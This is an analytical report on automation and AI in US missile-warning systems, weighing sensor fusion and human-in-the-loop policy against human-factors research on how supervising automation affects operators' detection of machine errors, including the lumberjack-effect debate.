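Public descriptions of the new displays are even vaguer. Zachary Schadewald, a former space operator who manages the processing programme, says his team has designed "intuitive, mission-relevant tools that enhance decision-making." An intuitive tool could either plot the sensor readings beside the software's conclusion or hide the readings to keep the screen simple.

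### The satellites that will feed it

FORGE has to handle SBIRS and several new groups of satellites. Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR) is the direct successor to SBIRS. Albon reported in *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) that the first launch had already slipped to 2026. In April 2026, RTX (2026), whose Raytheon business makes the sensors, announced that it had delivered the second sensor and that the first satellite was complete. At the start of October, Albon still described the Space Force as preparing to field the new generation.

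The plan for the polar region is less settled. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities* reports that the Space Force requested no money for the two polar satellites in fiscal 2027, because it expects satellites in lower orbits to cover the area. The House Armed Services Committee put $415 million back into its version of the defence bill.

Those lower satellites will change the work more than Next-Gen OPIR will. A satellite 22,000 miles up can watch the same region all day, but one in low orbit soon passes over the horizon, so software must join short observations from many satellites into one track. Of the 154 low-orbit satellites planned, 42 were in orbit when Bloomberg reported on the programme in 2026. That report, carried by the Straits Times as *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, describes an internal Space Force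 document from January that warned of a "high probability" that the service would discover mission-critical defects only once the satellites were in orbit.

A crew would then receive tracks from sensors whose faults nobody had yet catalogued. Software trained on data from older satellites might not recognise those faults either. Petrov reportedly distrusted his satellites partly because they were new, and crews could have similar grounds for caution. But they would need to know which satellites contributed to a track, and a finished track may not show that.

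### A fictional sergeant in 2028

In *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023), Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues imagine what this could lead to. It is 2028, and Technical Sergeant Jack Nichols is on shift at Buckley. He has always dealt with false alarms by an "old school" method, comparing the warning with the sensor's settings and raw output. Then a modernisation programme brings in new sensors and machine-learning tools to manage the extra data, and Nichols can no longer access the raw data. When the system reports an incoming missile, he wonders whether it has malfunctioned, someone has hacked it, or the algorithm learned from flawed data. He has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and report it.

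Falcone and colleagues say that their vignettes are fictitious and were developed from open sources. They use them to argue for a US policy that would let a president order a delayed response to a warning, and the sergeant's predicament shows why someone might want such a policy. The vignette is not evidence that crews at Buckley use such a method today, or that FORGE will remove it. Block 10 is the only upgrade whose effect on raw data is public. It gathered that data into one place, but it may not have put any more of it on the operators' screens.

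Falcone and colleagues' reasoning deserves more weight than the story it accompanies. They point out that a machine-learning system needs examples, and nobody has examples of a nuclear attack. Engineers would have to simulate attacks using intelligence about enemy missiles, and that intelligence may be wrong. A system fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

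Buckley's crews count hundreds of missile launches every year, so calling launches infrequent overstates the shortage of real examples. There are plenty of examples of short-range missiles and some of long-range tests and space launches, but none of a large attack by intercontinental missiles. A learned system could therefore be very reliable at recognising a single rocket but untested on the event that matters most.

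Falcone and colleagues also argue that operators trust a system more the further they are from its data. A person reading a radar display decides whether a missile is there, but an algorithm may report only whether an attack is in progress. Because attacks almost never happen, it will correctly report "no attack" day after day and seem more accurate than it is. This record doesn't show that the algorithm can detect an attack, since a broken machine that could only report "no attack" would have the same record. The example can't show whether crews actually become overconfident in this way, which would need to be tested in experiments.

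### The case for automating more

Nobody could do this work without a great deal of automation, because software has to discard nearly all of the data before anyone looks at it. Each of the old Defense Support Program satellites had 6,000 detector cells and completed a sweep every ten seconds, so it took about 52 million readings a day. If noise crossed the detection threshold only once in a million readings, one satellite would produce about 52 false detections every day.

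The number of real missiles has grown too. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. About half a dozen people in a newly formed crew at Buckley worked on each track. An officer at the centre that received their reports remembered "sheer chaos." *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that the crew tracked nearly 200 missiles in October 2024. A person reading 200 brightness curves in three minutes would have less than a second for each.

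Newer weapons make the task harder still. A ballistic missile burns brightly for a few minutes and then coasts along a predictable path, so a system that sees the burn can estimate where the warhead will land. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and then manoeuvres within the atmosphere, so any prediction soon goes out of date and sensors have to keep following an object much dimmer than the rocket. *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied* (Taylor, 2026) describes a $446.8 million contract for a ground system, with a connection to FORGE, that will help satellites in medium orbit do this. Tracking is a job for software here, because a human reader might not see the faint moving points that are handed from one satellite to the next.

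Fatigue can also affect crews, whereas software applies the same rule at any hour. When Buckley moved to Block 10, its crews went from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, with four days on, four days off and then four nights. One of their officers told Faul that the work fell to people "around twenty years old" without much experience. A lieutenant in *First Warning* says that crews find it hard to lose focus because they know how important the mission is. That may well be true on a night when Iran is firing missiles, but most nights are much quieter, and tired people are often poor judges of their own alertness.

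Automation could also prevent false warnings, which is perhaps the best argument for it. A program can calculate where the Sun is, where its light will reflect from high cloud and whether a satellite is looking in that direction. It can also compare a suspicious signal with every similar one on file. In 1983 software of this kind might have rejected the sunlight before Petrov had to judge it. Faster processing would also leave a crew more of its three minutes to think. A slow warning gives people less time to take shelter. The Iranian missiles of January 2020 were in the air for about six minutes, and American troops used the warning to reach their bunkers.

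All of this is convincing about detection and tracking, but much less relevant to whether sensor data should be kept out of the crew's reach. An officer who wants to know whether a mass attack is real can check just five of the 200 tracks. If no satellite recorded any heat behind those five, she has excellent reason to doubt the rest. This check would have exposed the simulated attack of November 1979, though it would not expose an error that began in the sensor.

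Crews can also get faster without new software. Ayre reports that the October 2024 crew cut its processing times by more than 38 percent after its leader applied lessons from the April attack. The figure comes from Space Force publicity, so it may overstate the improvement.

### Chinese research on fusing sensors

China is building a warning system that, like the American one, uses infrared satellites and large ground radars. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Richter and Tom (2026) examine what Chinese specialists have written about the system's false alarms.

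Much of that writing is technical. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Three other researchers proposed combining several scans. When a possible target appears, software predicts the small area, or gate, where a real one would be on the next scan, and looks for it there. If random noise has a one-in-a-hundred chance of appearing in the gate on each scan, it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so three times in a row, provided each scan's noise is independent of the last. But sunlight on a cloud may still be there ten seconds later, in which case extra scans of the same cloud would add little.

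Other Chinese groups want to combine data from different sensors into one answer. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed such a system to identify ballistic missiles faster and with more automation. Several Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time.

Richter and Tom infer that China probably has no firm rule requiring confirmation by two kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology). They think the Chinese military likely prefers technical remedies to procedures that would slow a counterstrike. They also worry that combining sensor data into a single assessment makes it harder to trace a detection to the sensor that produced it.

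Suppose, for example, that the infrared data favour a real missile by 1,000 to 1, but a working radar that should have detected it by now has not, which favours no missile by 10 to 1. A program that combines the two as independent evidence gets 100 to 1 in favour of a missile, and the screen might show "high confidence." The same evidence would fail a rule that requires both sensors to confirm the attack. An officer who sees only the combined figure can't tell that the sensors disagree.

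The inference about Chinese practice is weaker than the point about fusion. Engineers write about engineering problems, so the fact that technical journals rarely discuss political safeguards is weak evidence that few exist. Richter and Tom concede that high confidence is difficult and that a country can fuse its data and still require two kinds of sensor. They list evidence that would change their view, such as separate assessments for each type of sensor or signs that the fused result is only advisory. They also cite a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation.

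The same worry applies to the United States. NORAD can still compare the satellites' fused reports with radar, but Raytheon designed the original FORGE framework to take data from almost any type of satellite or sensor, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force seeks modern missile warning architecture*. Crews could still make that comparison as long as they can see the results from each type of sensor separately.

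Russia also has both kinds of sensor. It has built new warning radars, and in 2015 it began launching a new series of infrared satellites, called Tundra, to replace the type that misled Petrov's crew. Each kind of sensor can provide an independent check on the other, but whether Russian officers benefit from this depends, as in China, on how their command centre combines the two.

### What current policy asks of the human

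Governments have mostly addressed AI in this field by promising to keep a person in charge of the final decision. In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that a human should remain "in the loop" in nuclear decision-making, as Richter and Tom note. The United States had gone slightly further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" and executing the President's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 addressed execution, stating that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a decision to use them.

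The 2022 wording is the most relevant of the three because "informing" could reasonably cover a warning crew. These commitments specify who must act, but none requires a crew to have access to raw data, to see each sensor's result separately or to practise reading either. An officer who read a fused result and pressed the release button would satisfy the wording, even if her console could not show her any individual sensor readings.

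## Why does supervising a machine make its errors harder to notice?

Some experiments have found that people who supervise a machine notice failures later than people who perform the task themselves, miss more of them or recover from them badly. A smaller number have found that supervisors spot more mistakes, as might be expected of people with less to do. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the poorer performance. None of these experiments used missile-warning crews, so applying their results to warning officers requires inference.

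### Watching for something that rarely happens

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where engineers had automated the controls and kept the operators to monitor them. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms to catch rare abnormalities, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Bainbridge thought operators would not watch closely for this if the equipment had worked acceptably for a long time. She added that making them keep a log would not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

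Operators who rely on an alarm can miss an error when the alarm fails, as happened in a 1987 airline crash in Detroit. A Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set, and all but one of the people on board died. According to *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), the crew relied on an automatic warning to catch such mistakes and did not check the settings themselves, but the warning failed.

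Researchers call this habit complacency, a failure to monitor a system that is usually reliable. In one experiment, people steered a cursor and managed fuel while dealing with engine malfunctions. They detected 70 percent of the malfunctions when they handled the engine task by hand, but less than 40 percent when they supervised a machine that did it. Pilots did better but still detected less than 60 percent. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection, also describes an experiment by the same group in which people caught fewer of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

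Some of the behaviour called complacency is sensible, because a person with several displays to watch has to neglect something. Wickens models where people look as a balance of four factors: how much a display stands out, how much effort it takes to reach, how often something happens there and how much the information matters. Raw sensor readings on a warning officer's console could do badly on the first three. If they sit behind two menus, do nothing to attract attention and have never differed from the software's output, she will probably stop opening them, however important they would be when the software is wrong.

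Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. A China Airlines Boeing 747 gradually lost power in an engine over the Pacific, but the autopilot corrected for the loss, so the pilots didn't notice until it could no longer do so. The plane fell thousands of feet before they regained control. Failures that give little sign are hard to notice even when nothing compensates for them. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures where the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 where it began to drift.

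A false missile warning sets off audible tones, so the officer does not need much vigilance to notice it. She is more likely to miss an earlier, quieter change that would give her reason to doubt the warning, such as the loss of a satellite ten minutes before. The half-hour limit also may not apply well to crews at Buckley, because they see real launches on most shifts. But convincing software errors are presumably rare, so the crews get little practice at noticing them.

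### Steering a cursor and watching an autopilot steer it

Early researchers on supervision asked whether a pilot should keep flying the plane just to stay alert to failures. Laurence Young reported in 1969 that people who watched a control task took two to five times as long to detect a failure as people who performed it. Arye Ephrath found the reverse in 1975. People in a landing simulator detected failures sooner, and missed fewer, when an autopilot was flying. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (1977), Wickens and Kessel tried to find out why the results differed.

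Five student pilots at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. In other trials, they watched a simulated autopilot do it. The researchers adjusted the autopilot's delay for each student so that it was about as inaccurate as the student was. At unpredictable moments, the controls "failed". The position of the stick, which had mainly set the cursor's speed, now mainly set its acceleration, which made the cursor much harder to control. The students had six seconds to pull a trigger if they noticed.

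All five students reacted faster when they were steering. On trials with no second task, they caught an average of about 69 percent of the failures when they watched and 48 percent when they steered. They also raised slightly more false alarms when they watched. After allowing for these, Wickens and Kessel judged that steering made detection considerably faster and only slightly less accurate.

The researchers attributed the steering students' faster detection to what they felt in their hands. When the cursor began to move abnormally, a student who was steering started to correct it within a second or two and could feel the change in his own movements, while a student who was watching had only the screen. The steering students' extra misses could also be explained by these corrections, because correcting the cursor kept it closer to the target and so removed some of the visible evidence of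 a fault.

A follow-up that Gawron describes cast doubt on this explanation. The two researchers removed the joystick's resistance, expecting detection to get worse, but it did not. The students' hands still moved, so they may still have had some of the cue. The idea does help to explain Ephrath's result, because the failures in his experiment gradually pushed the aircraft off course without changing how it handled, which left little for a pilot's hands to detect. In a later study, he and Renwick Curry tested 15 professional pilots in simulated landings. The pilots missed failures only in the direction of flight they were controlling themselves, never in the one the autopilot was controlling.

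To reconcile these findings, William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person detect failures if doing so provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them, but otherwise only adds work.

Rouse's rule gives no general reason to make missile warning officers do more by hand. They have no joystick, so they cannot get the cue that seems to have made the students faster. The delays in these experiments also lasted only seconds, which can be critical in a cockpit but matter less to someone with about three minutes. Manual work would help an officer only if it involved the faulty part of the system. If she fitted a track to the satellite's readings herself, she might find that one of them did not fit, which she could not discover by pressing the button that releases the finished report.

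People may supervise a task better if they have done it themselves. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested 18 people and found that those who controlled the system detected changes in it faster and more accurately than those who only monitored it. Learning by controlling also made people better monitors, but learning by monitoring did not improve their control. An officer who once worked with sensor readings might therefore be a better judge of software that reads them, for as long as she keeps that skill.

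### When the machine does the thinking

Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment is closer to an officer's job because it involved decisions rather than steering. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend an answer. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, from deciding alone to leaving the decision to the program. The program then failed, and participants had to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris measured their situation awareness and how long they took to decide after the failure.

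People with more automation knew less about the situation, and low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. Both effects were fairly consistent across the levels of control. A later analysis scored each at −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that every increase in automation made things worse. Participants did better at intermediate levels, where they still made part of the decision, than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost awareness because they passively received the answer instead of working it out.

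The experiment fits that explanation but can't rule out others. People might also have been slow because they needed a moment to realise the program had gone and to start again without it. Automation did not change their reported workload, so they do not seem to have lost track simply because they felt they had nothing to do.

Memory research offers a reason why passive work would weaken a person's awareness of the situation. People remember an answer better if they produced it themselves than if they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Wickens summarises it as "if you don't act, you can't remember." For example, a person who chooses a route has to compare it with the alternatives and remembers some of that comparison, while a person who approves a suggested route may never consider the alternatives.

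Kaber and Endsley use the term "passive information processor" for someone who observes what another controller does and accepts or rejects it. Buckley's operators come close to this when they review a report the software has written. They may also examine and discuss the track, which would make the work more active.

A study of ship faults is perhaps the nearest comparison with a fused assessment, because the machine provided a diagnosis. José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier (2000), whose work Gawron summarises, gave 30 maritime students one of two support systems. One required students to enter readings from the disturbed parts of the ship before it gave advice, and the other was fully automatic. Both systems gave the same advice, but the students with the automatic one took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the systems, the students who had entered readings also approached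 problems in a more structured way. If warning officers resemble those students, an officer who has to enter or confirm two or three sensor readings might understand the verdict better than one who simply receives it.

Losing sight of the readings may matter as much as losing an active role. *Humanwashing* attributes the loss of awareness to information flowing to the machine instead of to the human. An operator who works through the evidence herself continually learns whether the readings match what she expected. She loses that feedback when the software reads the evidence and shows her only its conclusion.

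Still, taking work away from people can sometimes improve their awareness. Kaber and Endsley tested 30 university students on a game in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Ten levels of automation divided four tasks differently between student and computer: watching the screen, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. In some trials, the computer abruptly handed all the work back to the student for a minute at a time. In others, the screen froze at random moments and the student answered questions about what was there, what it meant and what would happen next.

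The students recovered worst from the handovers if they had been queuing boxes for the computer to process. They had been thinking about future boxes and had ignored the current state of the screen. This fits the idea that supervision weakens awareness. But the students' answers to the questions showed that they understood the situation better when the computer chose among the options, even under full automation, than when they chose for themselves. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to choosing, which took up time the students could have spent looking at the screen.

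*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) appears to be the full account of this experiment. They also report that students performed worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone, so sharing a task is not always a good compromise.

Automation might have improved the Buckley crew's understanding during Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, because operators who don't have to process every track have more time to ask whether the whole picture makes sense. However, they might spend that time on other tasks, such as answering the telephone.

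*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports another experiment, with a division of labour much like a warning officer's. A computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation, which supports leaving people a real decision at the end. But the experiment measured how quickly pilots responded, not whether they would have noticed if the computer had picked the wrong target.

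### Catching up in three minutes

Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building a running mental picture of it. She pointed out that this picture consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process and expects to need again, rather than raw data. An operator who has only been supervising has made few of them, so if he has to take over quickly, he must act on minimal information until he has had time to check and think.

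An officer who can call up the data after an alert therefore probably still needs a mental picture of the situation beforehand. The readings would show her what the satellite had measured, but she would not yet have worked out what they should look like that night, given the cloud, the angle of the Sun and the satellites in use. A warning officer in the middle of a shift is better placed than a plant operator who has just walked in, because she has been watching other events and may know which sensors are working. How much this helps probably depends on whether her work requires her to make predictions before the machine gives its answer.

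Bainbridge also argued that a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, because the computer can apply them faster and use more measurements and stricter criteria. At most, the operator can judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what standard the operator should apply. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task." If people must check the details, she argued, the computer should use methods and speeds they can follow, even if another way would be more efficient.

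Warning software would be hard to slow down that much, since it searches millions of readings a day. Her argument also seems too strong if it means that nobody can usefully check a faster machine, because checking an answer can be much easier than calculating it. The officers who rejected the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 asked whether the computer's result was plausible and compared it with the sensors' direct lines, without following the computer's steps. Such checks can take less than a minute, even if a person would need days to repeat the calculation behind the warning.

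The officer also has other demands on her attention. Gawron describes another experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which mental arithmetic made people who were watching an autopilot worse at detecting failures, but a second steering task did not. For people who were steering, a second steering task was a bigger problem than arithmetic. Wickens and Kessel's explanation is that monitoring depends on perception and thought, and arithmetic competes for both. A conference call probably would too, so an officer who is explaining the warning to other command posts may be less able to examine it.

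People who supervise a machine may not realise how much awareness they have lost. Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* reports a recent experiment by George Nasser and colleagues, in which people travelled about six kilometres in a simulator, either driving by hand or with the car driving itself. Those in the automated car rated their own awareness higher, yet they travelled further before reacting to both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and unexpected ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Some of the delay may have come from having to take back the controls, which a warning officer would not have to do. The ratings are more relevant to warning crews because they suggest that feeling alert is poor evidence of being alert.

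Programmers who supervise AI software have begun to describe a similar problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects reports from developers who review code written by AI agents. These developers can become "cognitively distant" from the code and struggle to find and fix even simple problems. The evidence is mostly self-reported, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

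### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Wickens calls the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls. A higher degree of automation improves results while the machine is right but worsens them when it fails, and designers who want the improvement have to accept some of the harm.

He and his colleagues tested this with a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Participants had to move the arm to a target using three camera views, which is difficult to do by hand. Some also saw an orange line showing the correct path. For others, an autopilot followed the line. Participants practiced for several hours and then completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh trial, the computer used the wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. The collision alarm also failed.

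The autopilot gave the best performance until the seventh trial, when it gave the worst. The line alone helped people in the normal trials and reduced their performance very little when it was wrong. Wickens takes this as support for his advice to automate diagnosis rather than decisions. He adds that a computer model of where people look accurately predicted the size of the performance loss, which suggests that much of it came from people failing to monitor the path.

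The people who steered by the orange line could also see the table through the cameras, so they could check the line against it. A warning officer may lack this safeguard, because an officer who receives only a fused assessment has no raw data to check it against.

In 2014 Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, covering 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. To rank the machines, they assumed that one is more automated than another if it does more of the work within a stage, helps at a later stage, or helps at more stages. Within each experiment, they gave manual work rank 0, the least automated version rank 1, and so on. They did not try to establish whether the same rank meant the same degree of automation in different experiments.

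They ranked the outcomes in the same way, treating two conditions as tied unless the original researchers had found a statistically significant difference. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time. A tau of +1 means the outcome measure was higher for the more automated condition in every pair, and −1 means it was always lower. Suppose an experiment compares manual work, a diagnostic aid and a decision aid, and only the decision aid gives significantly better results. The more automated condition does better in two of the three pairs, and the third is a tie. The formula, which adjusts for ties, gives 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Finally, they averaged the taus across the experiments.

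| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Manual performance after the machine broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but just short of significance |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower, barely significant |

These figures measure how consistently an outcome rises or falls with automation, not by how much. An effect that halves performance can produce the same tau as one that lowers it by 5%, so nobody can use the −0.34 to predict how many more errors a warning crew would miss.

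The awareness result matters most to the explanation, but it is uncertain. Five of the eleven experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found more awareness. Wickens himself calls the effect weak and says the correlation does not prove that lost awareness causes the poor response to failures. Some of the experiments also inferred low awareness from mistakes such as following wrong advice, which comes close to treating the same mistakes as both cause and effect.

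The sharpest loss appeared where automation moved from analysing the situation to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments seem to have contributed to the second figure, and the same three researchers carried out both. Wickens and his colleagues attribute the loss to the generation effect, since people who choose the action themselves have to keep up with the situation. Other researchers have disputed how far this applies to trained professionals.

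### Where a fused assessment falls

This scheme puts a fused assessment on the safer side of the line, so a warning officer who receives one should lose only a little awareness. But diagnosis is most of her job, and once she accepts the machine's diagnosis, she only has to decide how confident to be. If the display also shows "high confidence", it in effect suggests that answer too, and she may be closer to the group that did badly. No experiment has tested this, but if it is true, the confidence label is a more important part of the design than it looks.

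The meta-analysis's breakdown result also involves a different kind of failure from a false warning. It comes from cases in which the machine stopped completely and people had to resume the work by hand, so they would normally have known that the machine was no longer helping them. During a false warning, the computer keeps running and looks normal, so the officer has to notice the error before she can respond to it. The people whom the orange line guided into the table are a better comparison, though they had no other sensor site to telephone.

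Wickens also reports that people respond worst the first time a machine fails, because the failure takes them by surprise. People improve when researchers repeat a failure, and NORAD's staff rejected the false attack of 6 June 1980 much faster than the one three days earlier. An officer today might serve an entire tour without seeing the software report a convincing false attack, so if it ever does, it will probably be the first failure she has dealt with.

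## Do trained professional crews show the same weakness?

Most of the experiments behind the lumberjack effect used students who had practised an unfamiliar task for a few hours. A warning officer has trained for one job and does it on every shift, so she may notice sooner when something looks wrong. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, have argued that results from novices may not apply to trained professionals. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Those four gave little sign that more automation harmed performance or awareness.

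But these experiments are weak evidence either way. One had six participants, who were military personnel working outside their own speciality, and another had three in each condition. Such small experiments rarely produce significant differences, so the meta-analysis may have counted them as ties only because too few people took part.

A third experiment resembles missile warning more closely. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a computer aid that pointed out aircraft on course to come too close together. The controllers did better with the aid when it was reliable. When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. In their table, Jamieson and Skraaning record the experiment as zero on every measure, while Endsley has cited it in support of the lumberjack effect.

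The fourth study tested airline pilots, and Jamieson and Skraaning's table gives only its result for routine performance. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, who ran it, also tested the effect of inaccurate advice. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001) describes how they gave pilots under time pressure an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Accurate advice helped, but pilots given inaccurate advice did worse than pilots who had no aid, so their training did not fully protect them. The loss was larger when the aid recommended actions than when it only described the ice.

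### A stuck valve in a Norwegian simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes mainly from an experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and the plant's behaviour. The experiment took place in Norway in 2002, according to their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They published it much later, as a test of the lumberjack effect.

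Eight crews of three licensed operators carried out a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. A computerised procedure guided them through it. Every crew worked at four levels of automation, the lowest of which was manual work.

In the first part, which took about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that each pressure relief valve closed afterwards. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut a separate block valve to stop the loss of coolant. The stuck valve mattered again when the simulator introduced another problem, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and once more when the reactor finally shut down automatically.

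The researchers measured how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the task and how heavy they found the workload. To measure situation awareness, they asked the operators at the end of each scenario to rate the importance of eight plant readings, such as pressures or temperatures, and compared the ratings with those of experts.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that more automation did not significantly affect workload or how well crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. When asked about out-of-the-loop problems, however, operators reported more difficulty with the more automated versions, as the effect predicts.

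### Did the experiment test a failure of the machine?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They first objected that the valve had failed but the procedure software had not. They wanted a test in which the software suggested a wrong step or left out something critical about the valves. It is hardly surprising that more automation does no harm when it helps people manage faults and is working properly.

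This objection matters most for missile warning. The crews in Norway were roughly like warning officers who have working software and one broken radar. But in a false warning, the software itself gives the wrong answer.

Skraaning and Jamieson had a reasonable response in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which used three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. In real accidents, working software may receive bad data from a sensor, or do exactly what its designers intended in a situation they had not foreseen. The procedure software could not continue past the stuck valve because the conditions for its next step had not been met. Endsley sided with Wickens on most points but agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that this kind of failure was realistic.

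Still, software that stops halfway through a procedure alerts the crew that something has gone wrong with it, while a false missile warning gives no such sign. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that professionals can cope when automation gets stuck, but it provides little evidence on whether they would notice a convincing mistake.

The second objection concerned the awareness questionnaire. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that operators may have worked out what was happening only towards the end, when they answered the questions. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness has been fully validated for this kind of plant. They added that the operators had dealt with the valve throughout the scenario, so were not trying to remember one brief event. They had also based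 the questionnaire on an earlier method that tracked operators' eyes. Its scores had correlated moderately with those of an established awareness test.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. A warning officer who rated satellite coverage as very important would get full marks on the questionnaire even if she did not know that she had lost a satellite.

Jamieson and Skraaning have a better answer to the criticism of their sample size. They tested only eight crews, which the critics suspected were too few to detect a real effect. The researchers then added data from two more scenarios in the same series and calculated that this gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect. They again found no effect on response time or task performance. Their calculation assumes an effect of a particular size, so they could still have missed a smaller one. But Endsley's 2024 criticism did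 not address this larger analysis.

She also argued that the crews could not have been surprised for long, since every scenario included a stuck relief valve. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the solution was not obvious. Some crews never thought of the block valve, and others found it late or did not use it again in the next scenario. This shows that the task remained difficult, but not that the fault still surprised the crews. Wickens's claim that people respond worst to the first failure applies, at most, to the first of each crew's four scenarios.

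Two smaller objections remain. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation helped the crews in routine work but made them worse at handling failures. Wickens and colleagues also thought that the operators' own reports of being out of the loop deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. People can misjudge their own awareness, as Macquarie's participants did, though they overestimated theirs.

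### Other simulator studies and the accident record

In the same year, the Norwegian researchers' programme ran an experiment in a French simulator, and this one did measure routine performance. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This result would strongly support Jamieson and Skraaning if the participants had been real crews. According to their slides, however, most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. A later table in the same slides mistakenly lists the participants as licensed operators.

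A 2009 study used much more automation. The computer started a simulated plant from cold and brought it to half power, while operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and narrowed these to 17 probable cases, which an expert then examined more closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

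They also raise a more basic problem, which is that the degree of automation is hard to measure. For an experiment in 1998, they tried to calculate how automated each of six scenarios was from the number of automatic devices involved and how long each was active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. If experts can't agree which of two situations is more automated, it is hard to test a claim about what more automation does. Comparing the old and new American warning systems would be difficult for the same reason, because one might automate more of the detection and the other more of the report.

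Endsley argued more broadly that professionals have already shown the weakness in real accidents. She judged that 58 percent of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review involved a loss of situation awareness by crews who were out of the loop. In her view, the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few studies in which crews coped do not refute it.

The accidents show that trained people can lose track of an automated system, but not how often this happens, because a list of accidents omits the flights on which pilots caught the problem. They also don't show that the same pilots would have done better with less automation. Endsley is right that a few good performances cannot disprove an increase in risk. But anyone who relies on the effect to design a control room needs to know roughly how large the increase is for professionals, and no one in this dispute could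 give a figure.

Jamieson and Skraaning think the evidence from realistic settings shows no reliable pattern, while Endsley considers the effect well established. Both sides agree that experiments should include more varied and realistic failures, which would also help with missile warning.

### Railway signallers

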